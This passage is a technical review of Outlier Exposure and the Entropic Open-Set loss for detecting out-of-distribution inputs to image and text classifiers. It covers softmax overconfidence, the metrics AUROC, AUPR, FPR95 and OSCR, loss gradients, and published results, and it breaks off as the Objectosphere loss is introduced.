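# Outlier Exposure and Network Agnostophobia: training classifiers on outliers, and what the evaluations show

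## Why do classifiers give confident answers to inputs they do not know?

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. Once in use, it also receives pictures of things that are not on the list. An ordinary neural network assigns these to a listed class too, often with high probability. Outlier Exposure and two closely related methods, the Entropic Open-Set and Objectosphere losses, add inputs that belong to none of the classes to the training data and train the network to give them low confidence. This is meant to lower its confidence on other kinds of unfamiliar input too, including those missing from the training data.

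Two groups published the idea in late 2018. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, came to it from anomaly detection. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* ("agnostophobia" is the fear of the unknown), came to it from open-set recognition, a branch of computer vision that deals with classes missing from the training data. The groups seem to have worked independently, since neither paper cites the other. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) also call the two methods concurrent in their survey of the field, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

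### From features to probabilities

Most of a classifier's layers serve to turn the input $x$ into a list of numbers, the feature vector $F(x)$. The last layer computes one score for each class, called a logit, as a weighted sum of those features: $l_c(x) = w_c \cdot F(x) + b_c$. A function called softmax then converts the $K$ logits into $K$ probabilities:

$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{l_c(x)}}{\sum_{c'=1}^{K} e^{l_{c'}(x)}}$$

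The denominator is the sum of all the numerators, so the probabilities always add up to 1, and none is left for "none of these". A digit classifier that receives the letter B must divide all its probability among the digits 0 to 9. Its least confident possible output is 10% for each digit.

The exponential in softmax helps explain why the network often names a digit with high confidence. Suppose the B yields a logit of 3 for the digit 8 and 0 for each of the other nine digits. Since $e^3$ is about 20.1, the 8 receives a probability of 20.1/29.1, or 69%. If the feature vector doubles in length without changing direction, and the last layer has no constant terms $b_c$, every logit doubles and the 8 receives 98%. The Euclidean length of the feature vector, called its feature magnitude, therefore affects confidence directly, and the Objectosphere loss uses this effect.

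Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between them. In a digit classifier, subtracting 10 from all ten logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. An input that strongly resembles an 8 can therefore get the same probabilities as one that resembles an 8 only weakly and the other digits even less.

Ordinary training does not correct this. The standard loss, cross-entropy, is $-\log p_y(x)$ for an input whose correct class is $y$, so training pushes the probability of the correct class towards 1. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, *ADS-C* (2026) reports a median top probability above 0.99999. Every training picture belongs to one of the classes, so the loss does not constrain the output for pictures that belong to none. The network learns to estimate the probability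 of each class *given that* the input belongs to one of them. An answer of "8, 99%" means that if this is a digit, it is almost certainly an 8. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) collects similar warnings from papers going back to 2016, including that softmax can reliably capture only the ambiguity in the data, not a model's unfamiliarity with an input.

Hendrycks and Gimpel measured this overconfidence in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). They trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and tested it on other images. The probability it gave its top class averaged 86% on handwritten characters from other alphabets, 92% on printed letters and 91% on random noise.

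In the same experiments, the probabilities for genuine digits tended to be higher than those averages, so ranking inputs by confidence was still informative even where the probabilities themselves were misleading. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) offers a reason. Deep networks extract features that are useful for the training task, and inputs without those features tend to get low confidence. This filtering is absent in simple low-dimensional problems, where inputs far from the training data get high confidence. Dhamija and colleagues found a related pattern, with unknown inputs often having shorter feature vectors than known ones. The methods in both 2018 papers are designed to strengthen a tendency that ordinary networks already have.

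### Thresholds and reject classes

Hendrycks and Gimpel used the ranking to build a detector. It scores each input by its maximum softmax probability (MSP), the largest of the $K$ class probabilities, and treats the input as unknown if the MSP falls below a chosen threshold. The method needs no retraining or outliers, which is a large part of why *VOLTA* (2026) still calls it a reference point. *VOLTA* also notes that softmax confidence can be arbitrarily high on inputs from outside the training distribution.

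The other, older remedy is a reject class, also called a background or garbage class, which is an extra output $K+1$ that the network learns from examples of outliers. Dhamija and colleagues trace learning with rejection to work on character recognition in 1957, and by 2018 a background class was standard in systems that locate objects in photographs. The new methods also train on outliers but add no output. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant-disease classifiers, includes both approaches. Its reject-class network has a sixth output for outliers, while its Outlier Exposure network keeps the original five outputs and learns to spread probability evenly over them when the input is an outlier.

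### Which inputs count as unknown

The *known classes* are the ones a network learns to tell apart, and inputs from their training distribution are *in-distribution*. *Training outliers* are inputs outside the known classes that are used in training. *Unknown inputs* are test inputs that belong to no known class and whose source or class had no part in training. Dhamija and colleagues call the classes of training outliers "known unknowns" and those that appear only at test time "unknown unknowns". They point out that there are infinitely many classes outside the known ones, so training outliers can cover only a small subset of them. The case for training on outliers depends on how well low confidence on them carries over to unknown inputs.

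Unknown inputs are harder to recognise as unknown when they closely resemble the known classes. These are called *near* unknowns, and the rest are called *far* unknowns. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, includes both kinds in its tests of a CIFAR-10 classifier, whose classes include airplanes, birds and trucks. The near unknowns are photographs of other objects, such as apples and bottles, from the datasets CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The far unknowns are handwritten digits, photographed house numbers, textures and scenes.

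The line between near and far unknowns is not fixed, though. ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, is so varied that Zhang and colleagues could not sort unknowns by meaning. They sorted them by how poorly existing detectors did, which makes the near group harder by construction. They count iNaturalist, a set of nature photographs, as far, while the survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) counts it as near for the same known classes. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) replaced such judgments with distances computed by CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. By this measure, house numbers were at a middle distance from CIFAR-10 but far from Tiny ImageNet. Nearness depends on both the unknown input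 and the known classes, and two papers that report "near" results may be reporting different things.

Researchers also distinguish between *semantic shift*, where the input belongs to a new class, and *covariate shift*, where its appearance has changed but its correct label has not. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives examples from driving. A bicycle is a semantic shift for a system that has no bicycle class, and familiar traffic at night is a covariate shift. A classifier should normally still label a blurred dog as a dog, and rejecting it counts as an error. Yang and colleagues allow for exceptions, such as medical imaging, where a cautious user may want the system to reject anything that departs from the training data. Most research, however, focuses on semantic shift.

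*Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection* is the task of deciding whether an input comes from a distribution other than the training distribution. In *open-set classification*, the system must reject inputs of unknown classes and also label the known ones correctly. In practice the two fields differ mostly in convention. According to Yang and colleagues, OOD researchers usually take one whole dataset as known and other datasets as unknown, while open-set researchers split the classes of a single dataset. They also state in their survey that open-set recognition discourages extra training data because its theory requires a guaranteed bound on risk, though Dhamija and colleagues did use extra data. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that the fields had exchanged ideas so little that training on outliers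 was considered new in each, under a different name.

### How researchers score a detector

Suppose a digit classifier receives six digits and four letters. Sorted by MSP, the results are:

| Input | MSP | Label given |
|---|---|---|
| digit | 0.99 | correct |
| digit | 0.97 | correct |
| digit | 0.95 | correct |
| letter | 0.93 | none is correct |
| digit | 0.90 | wrong |
| digit | 0.80 | correct |
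| letter | 0.70 | none is correct |
| letter | 0.60 | none is correct |
| digit | 0.55 | correct |
| letter | 0.40 | none is correct |

**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random unknown input looks more outlying than a random in-distribution input, which here means that it has a lower MSP. The letter has the lower MSP in 19 of the 24 pairs of one letter and one digit, so the AUROC is 79%, compared with 50% for guessing. On real data, Zhang and colleagues measured an AUROC for MSP of 88% on near unknowns and 91% on far ones with CIFAR-10 as the known classes, and 76% and 85% with ImageNet-1K. With CIFAR-100, near unknowns were easier to detect than far ones, at 80% and 78%.

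**AUPR**, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on how common outliers are and which group the detector is meant to find, so it is hard to interpret without knowing both. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are outliers, and recall is the share of outliers that the detector flags. From the bottom of the table up, precision is 1/1 at the first letter caught, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and 4/7 at the fourth. The average, a common way to compute the area, is 75%. Guessing would score about 40% here, because four inputs in ten are letters. If the detector is meant to find digits instead, the same table gives 88%, and guessing would score 60%. Hendrycks and colleagues used one outlier for every five in-distribution inputs, so guessing would score about 17% there.

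**FPR95** is the false positive rate at the threshold that correctly identifies 95% of positives, but papers differ on which inputs count as positive. Hendrycks and colleagues treat outliers as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged when 95% of outliers are detected. Most later papers, such as *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), treat in-distribution inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of outliers wrongly accepted when 95% of in-distribution inputs are accepted.

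With so few inputs, 95% has to mean all of them. To catch all four letters, the detector must flag everything that scores 0.93 or below. That includes three of the six digits, so the original convention gives 50%. To keep all six digits, the same detector must accept everything that scores 0.55 or above. That includes three of the four letters, so the later convention gives 75%. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) pointed out this mismatch in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* and constructed a set of scores for which one convention gives 46% and the other 80%.

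Recent papers still use conflicting conventions for FPR95. *Disentangled Graph Prompting for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2026) counts false alarms on in-distribution inputs, as the 2018 paper did. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical-imaging benchmark, names outliers as the positive class but sets the threshold on in-distribution data. FPR95 values from two papers are comparable only if both used the same convention.

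None of these scores depends on whether the classifier labels the digits correctly. The **OSCR curve** (for open-set classification rate), which Dhamija and colleagues introduced, does. For each threshold $\theta$ it plots two quantities against each other:

$$\text{CCR}(\theta) = \frac{\text{known inputs with the correct label and } p > \theta}{\text{all known inputs}}$$

$$\text{FPR}(\theta) = \frac{\text{unknown inputs with } \max_c p_c \ge \theta}{\text{all unknown inputs}}$$

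CCR is the correct classification rate. False positives here are unknown inputs accepted as known, as in the later FPR95 convention. In the example, a threshold of 0.94 accepts no letters and leaves three of the six digits correctly classified, a CCR of 50%. Lowering the threshold to 0.75 accepts one of the four letters and raises the CCR to 67%. With no threshold, the curve ends at a CCR of 83%, the classifier's ordinary accuracy. The misread digit has an MSP of 0.90, higher than three of the four letters, and counts towards the AUROC like any other digit, but it never adds to the CCR.

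The share of known inputs classified correctly can be much lower at the left end of the curve, where the system accepts hardly any unknown inputs, than at the right. Dhamija and colleagues tested an ordinary softmax network, trained on MNIST digits, with handwritten characters from the Devanagari script. At a threshold that admitted one Devanagari character in ten, the network still classified 90% of the digits correctly. That figure fell to 8% at one in a hundred and to zero at one in a thousand.

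## How does Outlier Exposure train a network, and what did it first achieve?

Outlier Exposure adds a second term to the loss that a network already trains on. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote the combined objective in a general form, so that it would also fit models that are not classifiers:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\Big[\mathcal{L}(f(x),y) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}^{\text{OE}}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{OE}}(f(x'),f(x),y)\big]\Big]$$

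Here $f$ is the network and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average. $\mathcal{L}$ is the original loss on in-distribution inputs $x$ with labels $y$. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{OE}}$ is the penalty that involves the training outliers $x'$, and $\lambda$ is its weight. If the original task has no labels, $y$ drops out of the formula.

The formula leaves $\mathcal{L}_{\text{OE}}$ open because the right penalty depends on how the detector scores inputs. A detector that uses MSP works best if the classifier assigns outliers nearly equal probabilities across classes, while one that uses a density model needs outliers to have low likelihood.

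In their code repository, *outlier exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich say the network learns "heuristics" that separate anomalies from in-distribution samples and generalize to new distributions. The loss does not guarantee this generalization, so the evidence for it comes from experiments.

### The loss for classifiers

For a classifier, the objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}^{\text{OE}}}\big[H(U;p(x'))\big], \qquad H(U;p) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\log p_c$$

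The first term is ordinary cross-entropy on labelled data. The second is the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution $U$ to the network's output on outliers. In effect, each outlier has a label that gives each of the $K$ classes a probability of $1/K$. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the target could instead follow the class frequencies when some classes are much more common than others, but the uniform target worked well enough on their data.

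The penalty is lowest, at $\log K$, when all the class probabilities are equal, and it grows without limit as any of them approaches zero. *Taylor Outlier Exposure* (2024) explains that a confident output has a large penalty because one class has a probability near 1, which makes $-\log p$ large for all the others and so raises the average.

To see how the penalty changes the network, it helps to rewrite it in terms of the logits. Since $\log p_c = l_c - \log\sum_j e^{l_j}$,

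$$H(U;p) = \log\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{l_j} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K} l_c$$

The software library PyTorch-OOD computes the loss in this form, with a default weight of 0.5. (The formula in the documentation text of PyTorch-OOD's *Source code for pytorch_ood.loss.oe* has the opposite sign and a sum where the average should be, but the code itself is correct.) The derivative of the first part with respect to the logit $l_k$ is $e^{l_k}/\sum_j e^{l_j}$, which is simply $p_k$. The second part contributes $-1/K$. Together they give

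$$\frac{\partial H(U;p)}{\partial l_k} = p_k - \frac{1}{K}$$

Training moves each logit against its gradient, so on an outlier it lowers the logit of every class with more than an equal share of the probability and raises the logits of the rest. The gradient of ordinary cross-entropy is $p_k - 1$ for the correct class and $p_k$ for every other class, so training on labelled data always raises the correct logit and lowers the others.

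Suppose a network with three classes gives an outlier the probabilities 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. With natural logarithms, the penalty is (0.105 + 2.659 + 3.507)/3, or about 2.09. Its gradient on the three logits is about 0.57, −0.26 and −0.30. If training could adjust the logits directly, one gradient descent step of size 1 would change the probabilities to about 0.79, 0.14 and 0.06 and lower the penalty to 1.65. The gradient reaches zero only when each class has a probability of one third, where the penalty is at its minimum of $\ln 3$, about 1.10.

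In a real network, the step changes weights that also determine the predictions on labelled data. If the network were trained on outliers alone, it could minimize the penalty by giving equal probabilities to every input. That solution would produce a high loss on the labelled data, so the network has to learn features that distinguish the outliers from the labelled data.

In *AOE*, Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used the same gradient to criticize the uniform target. For a small enough step, the gap between any two logits shrinks in proportion to the difference between their probabilities. In the example, the gap between the top two logits falls from 2.55 to 1.72. They call this over-softening, because it erases information about which known classes an outlier resembles. A school bus looks more like a truck than a cat, but the uniform target gives both classes the same probability. They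 instead use a softened version of the network's own predictions as the target. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, this reduced the share of near unknowns accepted at the 95% threshold from 19.8% to 17.4%. The largest improvement was on far unknowns with CIFAR-100, where the share fell from 54.8% to 46.1%.

### The same loss with narrower outliers

Hendrycks and colleagues took the uniform target from *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2017). That paper minimized the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, from the uniform distribution to the network's output. This divergence equals $H(U;p) - \log K$, so it differs from the Outlier Exposure penalty only by a constant and has the same gradient.

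The outlier data differed. In their first experiments, Lee and colleagues took training outliers from a single dataset, with mixed results. When the known classes were the digits in SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, and the training outliers came from CIFAR-10, AUROC rose from 65% to 100% on Tiny ImageNet and from 62% to 100% on LSUN, a set of scene photographs. The network had not been trained on either dataset.

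They then swapped the two datasets and kept the same loss. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained with house numbers as outliers detected other house numbers almost perfectly, but its AUROC fell from 40% to 32% on Tiny ImageNet and from 41% to 35% on LSUN. The ordinary network was already worse than guessing on both. Lee and colleagues suggested that house numbers did not cover the range of the other test images.

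Their remedy was to generate outliers close to the known classes, but Hendrycks and colleagues used large and varied collections of real data. Salehi and colleagues also credit Hendrycks and colleagues with extending the approach to density models, text and larger images, whereas Dhamija and colleagues worked on small-scale image classification.

### The recipe

The procedure starts with an ordinary classifier trained only on the known classes. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Hendrycks and colleagues trained a 40-layer wide residual network, a common type of image classifier, for 100 epochs (passes through the labelled data). They then fine-tuned a copy of it for ten more epochs with the combined loss, at a much lower learning rate. Each fine-tuning step used a batch of labelled images and a batch of outliers.

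For Places365, a dataset of scene photographs, they fine-tuned an existing network for five epochs. The text classifiers, small recurrent networks that read a sentence word by word, needed only two. Training with outliers from the start could work even better than fine-tuning, but it means training the whole network again.

The outliers came from three sources:

- For SVHN and the two CIFAR datasets, they used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web, after removing the pictures that also appear in CIFAR.
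- For Tiny ImageNet and Places365, they used ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 classes, without the thousand classes of ImageNet-1K.
- For text, they used sentences from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

Fine-tuning used only a fraction of the larger outlier collections, because an epoch ended when the labelled data ran out. When outliers are scarce, they run out first, so the plant-disease study *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* repeated its outliers until they matched the length of the labelled data.

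The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text. The best value depends on the outliers used to judge it. Lee and colleagues had tuned their settings, including the weight of the penalty, on 1,000 images from each outlier dataset, which can't be done for inputs nobody anticipated. Hendrycks and colleagues kept their test outliers out of the choice and made separate validation outliers, mostly by corrupting in-distribution images, though they also used images of pure random noise. To corrupt the images, they averaged pairs, cut images into 16 patches and shuffled them, inverted or shifted the colour channels, and added speckle noise. From the results they picked a value of $\lambda$ that had little effect on classification accuracy, and they kept it for all tests on the same kind of data.

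After fine-tuning, the classifier runs at the same speed as before, and the detector can still use the MSP.

### Scoring by distance from uniform

The training penalty depends on the probability of every class, but the MSP uses only the largest, so Hendrycks and colleagues also tried the penalty itself, $H(U;p)$, as a score. It is low when the network's output is close to uniform, so a low value marks an input as a likely outlier.

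Consider two outputs of a three-class network that have the same MSP:

| Output | MSP | $H(U;p)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.16 |

The first output fits an ambiguous input from the known classes, such as a handwritten digit that could be a 4 or a 9 but is clearly not a 0. The second is closer to what the network learned to produce for outliers. MSP cannot separate the two outputs, but $H(U;p)$ can, because the first output's near-zero probability for the third class adds a large term to the average.

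This score generally improved on MSP for networks trained with Outlier Exposure, especially when there were many classes. A likely reason is that with 200 classes, MSP uses one probability and ignores the other 199, although training pushed all of them towards the same value on outliers. The paper's main results still use MSP, so that only the training differs in the comparison with ordinary networks.

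### Results on images and text in 2018

For each set of known classes, Hendrycks and colleagues tested the detector on several kinds of unknown input. The image tests included synthetic noise, textures, scenes and objects from other datasets. The text tests included image captions, translation data and various kinds of web text. The table gives the AUROC averaged over these test sets and over ten training runs:

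| Known classes | Training outliers | MSP, ordinary network | MSP after Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 80 Million Tiny Images | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 80 Million Tiny Images | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 80 Million Tiny Images | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 kinds of object) | ImageNet-22K | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 (365 kinds of scene) | ImageNet-22K | 66.5% | 90.6% |
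| 20 Newsgroups (topics of online posts) | WikiText-2 | 82.7% | 97.7% |
| TREC (types of question) | WikiText-2 | 82.1% | 99.3% |
| SST (sentiment of film reviews) | WikiText-2 | 61.6% | 89.3% |

The average improved in every row. The share of pairs that the detector ranked in the wrong order fell from 10.7% to 2.2% for CIFAR-10, from 33.5% to 9.4% for Places365, and from 38.4% to 10.7% for the sentiment classifier, which had started close to guessing.

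CIFAR-100 remained difficult. When set to catch 95% of the outliers, the ordinary network wrongly flagged 62.7% of in-distribution images. Outlier Exposure reduced this to 38.5%, which would still be too many false alarms for most uses.

Such averages also depend on the choice of test sets. They give random noise the same weight as photographs of unfamiliar objects, though the two present very different problems. The SVHN result is striking because web photographs helped a digit classifier detect emojis and letters, which look very unlike photographs. But house numbers are so uniform that the ordinary network already reached 98%.

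More recent tests support the method on small images but show a smaller benefit on larger ones. Wan and colleagues trained networks with the original Outlier Exposure loss and tested them on OpenOOD v1.5. Compared with MSP on an ordinary network, AUROC on near unknowns rose from 88.0% to 94.8% for CIFAR-10 and from 80.3% to 88.3% for CIFAR-100. With 200 ImageNet classes as the known classes, it rose only from 83.3% to 84.5% on near unknowns and fell from 90.1% to 88.2% on far ones. These figures are not directly comparable with those of 2018, because the networks, training outliers and test sets all differ, but they show that the 2018 table is not a general estimate of what the method adds.

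*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) likewise found that Outlier Exposure improved a CIFAR-10 network's results on most tests with new classes, though not on handwritten digits. It also found that the network became less accurate on familiar classes whose appearance had changed.

### Density models and the margin loss

A density model estimates how probable an input is under the training distribution, without assigning it to a class. It can give outliers a higher probability than familiar inputs, even though outlier detection relies on their probability being lower. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a density model called Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured how many bits it needed to encode each colour value of an image. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. The model needed 3.46 bits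 for new CIFAR-10 images but only 2.39 for images of house numbers, a kind of image absent from its training data.

Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal in other types of density model and with other pairs of datasets. For instance, a model trained on pictures of clothing gave higher likelihood to handwritten digits than to clothing. The effect occurred in only one direction, as a model trained on house numbers did not give higher likelihood to CIFAR-10. For one family of models, they could explain the difference by the averages and variances of the pixel values in the two datasets and the curvature of the model. An input can therefore have a high likelihood without resembling the training data.

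Hendrycks and colleagues found the same problem in PixelCNN++, a density model that predicts an image pixel by pixel. When trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on images of house numbers, it had an AUROC of 15.8%. This means that when a house number was paired with a CIFAR-10 image, the model rated the house number as more normal about 84% of the time.

A density model has no class probabilities that training could push towards uniform. Hendrycks and colleagues instead used a margin loss, which compares an in-distribution image $x$ with an outlier $x'$:

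$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OE}} = \max\{0,\; N + \text{nll}(x) - \text{nll}(x')\}$$

Here nll is the negative log-likelihood, which is higher for less probable images, and $N$ is the number of pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels. Suppose the model assigns it an nll of 9,000 and assigns an outlier an nll of 6,500. The loss is 1,024 + 9,000 − 6,500 = 3,524, and training reduces it by making the outlier less probable relative to the CIFAR-10 image. Once the outlier's nll reaches 10,024, the loss is zero and the pair has no further effect. Without this limit, the model could keep lowering its loss by making outliers less and less probable, and get worse at its original task.

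Two epochs of fine-tuning raised the AUROC on house numbers from 15.8% to 75.8%. This corrected the reversal, but the detector still ranked about one pair in four wrongly. By comparison, an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier scored by MSP has an average AUROC of 91% on the far unknowns of OpenOOD v1.5, which include house numbers.

*An Outlier Exposure Approach to Improve Visual Anomaly Detection Performance* (2022) later applied the margin loss to a density model that detects anomalies in images from a mobile robot. The margin is an adjustable setting $\gamma$ instead of the number of pixels, and the outliers are examples of known anomalies, which ordinary density training would not use.

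The underlying problem is still open in 2026. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) cites AUROC values below 10% for Glow-type models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that generative models, which include density models, still do worse at this task than dedicated discriminative models, and attributes this to the same reversal.

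### Language models

A language model also estimates probabilities, but one token (a word or character) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, like a classifier with one class per token, so Hendrycks and colleagues could return to the uniform target. On outlier text, the additional loss pushes the prediction at every position towards equal probabilities for all tokens.

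They trained their models on the Penn Treebank, a collection of news text, then fine-tuned them for five epochs with WikiText-2 as the outliers. The detector scored short passages by the average number of bits per token, with higher averages counting as more outlying. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a uniform prediction takes about 13.3 bits per word. A model that has learned to predict news text uses far fewer bits for it, so the scores should clearly separate news from unfamiliar text if the uniform predictions learned on WikiText-2 generalize to other outliers.

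Average AUROC across several kinds of web text rose from 81.2% to 99.2% for the word-level model and from 77.5% to 86.3% for the character-level model. Both were small recurrent networks, which researchers have since replaced with Transformers trained on much more text. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2020) found that classifiers built on such Transformers detected unfamiliar text better than earlier models, even without outlier training, although their confidence scores for in-distribution and other text still overlapped.

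The outlier collections have grown too. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives C4, a large body of web text, as an example of what Outlier Exposure now uses for language. It also describes tasks that have no comparable collection, such as translating from a language with few speakers and detecting faults in industrial machines from sound. Machines seldom break down, so there are many recordings of normal operation but few of defects.

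## How do the Entropic Open-Set and Objectosphere losses work?

In their opening lines, Dhamija and colleagues attribute "agnostophobia" to engineers, who have reason to fear the unknown when they deploy a network whose behaviour far from its training data is undefined. The paper's title applies the word to the network, and a reviewer for NeurIPS 2018, which accepted the paper, objected. The reviewer had searched for the word without finding it, and thought that lower outputs on unknown inputs could even mean that the network was more afraid of them. The name has stuck anyway, and Ludwig's *Open-Set Recognition*, a documentation page for a machine-learning toolkit, uses it for the overconfidence itself.

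The practical motive was object detection. A detector first proposes regions of a photograph that might contain an object, then classifies each one. Many of these regions contain only background, and the classifier has to reject them without also rejecting real objects. The 2018 experiments, however, classify whole images. Another reviewer asked for a test inside a complete detector, but the published paper does not include one.

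### Unknown inputs and short feature vectors

The method builds on how ordinary networks represent unknown inputs. Dhamija and colleagues trained LeNet++, a small image classifier, on the MNIST digits. Its last feature layer outputs only two numbers, so each input can be plotted as a point on a plane. The digits formed ten lobes pointing away from the origin, and unknown inputs tended to land closer to the origin. The average feature magnitude, or distance from the origin, was 94.9 for digits and 32.3 for unknown inputs, but the two groups overlapped, with standard deviations of 27 and 18.

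*T2FNorm* (2023) offers an explanation for why unknown inputs have shorter feature vectors. Many networks use units that output zero unless they detect a particular pattern, and training on the known classes determines which patterns those are. An unknown input contains fewer of them, so more units stay at zero. By the same reasoning, an unknown input that contains many of these patterns will have a long vector. *COSTARR* (2025) describes this weakness with the "familiarity hypothesis" that detectors based on logits or softmax reject inputs that lack familiar features but fail on inputs with unexpected ones.

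The pattern is also less general than it seemed in 2018. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) measured feature magnitudes in a range of networks trained on ImageNet. Natural photographs of unknown classes often had longer feature vectors than ImageNet photographs, while noise images tended to have shorter ones. They point out that earlier support for the pattern came mostly from simple networks trained for a very long time.

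This limits detectors that use the magnitude of vectors from an ordinary network. The 2018 losses depend on it less, because they train the network to produce short vectors for outliers.

### The Entropic Open-Set loss

The first of the two losses concerns only the probabilities. For an input $x$ and a network with $K$ known classes, it is

$$J_E(x) = \begin{cases} -\log p_y(x) & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to known class } y \\[4pt] -\dfrac{1}{K}\displaystyle\sum_{c=1}^{K}\log p_c(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is a training outlier} \end{cases}$$

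The first line is ordinary cross-entropy. The second is the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution to the network's output, the same term $H(U;p)$ that Outlier Exposure adds for classifiers. Its minimum is therefore also at equal probabilities, and its gradient is also $p_k - 1/K$.

Outlier Exposure and the entropic loss weight outliers differently. Outlier Exposure averages the loss over known inputs and outliers separately, then multiplies the outlier average by $\lambda$. The entropic loss counts each outlier as one more training example, so the outliers' influence depends on how many there are. In *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, Van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026) treat the two losses as essentially equivalent apart from this weighting. One of them, Manuel Günther, also co-wrote the 2018 paper.

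Despite its name, the Entropic Open-Set loss differs from the entropy of the output, though both reach their optimum at equal probabilities. Ludwig's documentation describes a version that maximizes the entropy itself, $-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$. Suppose a three-class network gives an outlier the probabilities 0.998, 0.001 and 0.001. The gradient on the top logit is 0.998 − 0.333, or about 0.67, under the original loss, but only about 0.014 under the entropy version, nearly fifty times smaller. The entropy version therefore barely corrects the outliers that the network classifies most confidently.

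### Long feature vectors with uniform probabilities

$J_E$ has no explicit term for feature magnitude, yet it tends to shorten the feature vectors of outliers. We can see why in a last layer without biases (the constant terms $b_c$), where each logit $w_c \cdot F$ is proportional to the length of the feature vector $F$.

Keep the direction of the vector fixed, call its length $t$, and let $z_c$ be the logits at length 1. The outlier penalty becomes

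$$\log\sum_{c=1}^{K} e^{t z_c} - t\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K} z_c$$

The slope of the loss in $t$ is the average of the $z_c$ weighted by the class probabilities, minus their plain average. At $t = 0$ the probabilities are equal, so the slope is zero. As $t$ grows, probability shifts to the classes with larger $z_c$, so the slope never falls. Lengthening an outlier's vector in a given direction therefore never lowers the loss.

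Theorem 1 of Dhamija and colleagues shows that if the last layer has no biases, the loss on an outlier is smallest when the feature vector $F$ is zero. This is because $F = 0$ makes every logit zero, and equal logits give equal probabilities.

Adding biases to the logits could make the class probabilities unequal for a zero feature vector. With three classes and biases of 1, 0 and 0, the logits would be 1, 0 and 0, and the first class would receive a probability of 58%. The features would have to cancel the biases to make the probabilities equal, which a zero vector cannot do.

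The loss usually has minima other than the zero feature vector, which the theorem does not rule out. The probabilities are equal whenever the logits are equal, whatever value the logits share. Suppose there are two classes and three features, with $w_1 = (1,0,0)$ and $w_2 = (0,1,0)$. The feature vector $(0,0,40)$ gives both logits the value 0, and $(30,30,0)$ gives both the value 30. Both vectors minimize the loss, although their magnitudes are 40 and about 42.

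Such solutions are fragile because an unknown input that differs slightly from the training outliers could receive high confidence if the outliers have long vectors. For example, if the vector $(0,0,40)$ turns by three degrees towards $w_1$, the first logit rises to about 2.1 and the probability of the first class rises from 50% to 89%. If the vector has a magnitude of 5, the same turn raises the probability to only 57%.

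The range of feature vectors that give equal logits depends on the size of the feature layer. Requiring $K$ logits to be equal imposes at most $K-1$ linear conditions on the features, so ten classes impose at most nine. Dhamija and colleagues used 1,024 features for colour photographs, and the feature vectors that meet all the conditions then form a space of at least 1,015 dimensions. With only two features, as in LeNet++, normally only the origin meets them.

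### The Objectosphere loss

The second loss removes these other minima by adding a penalty on the magnitude itself:

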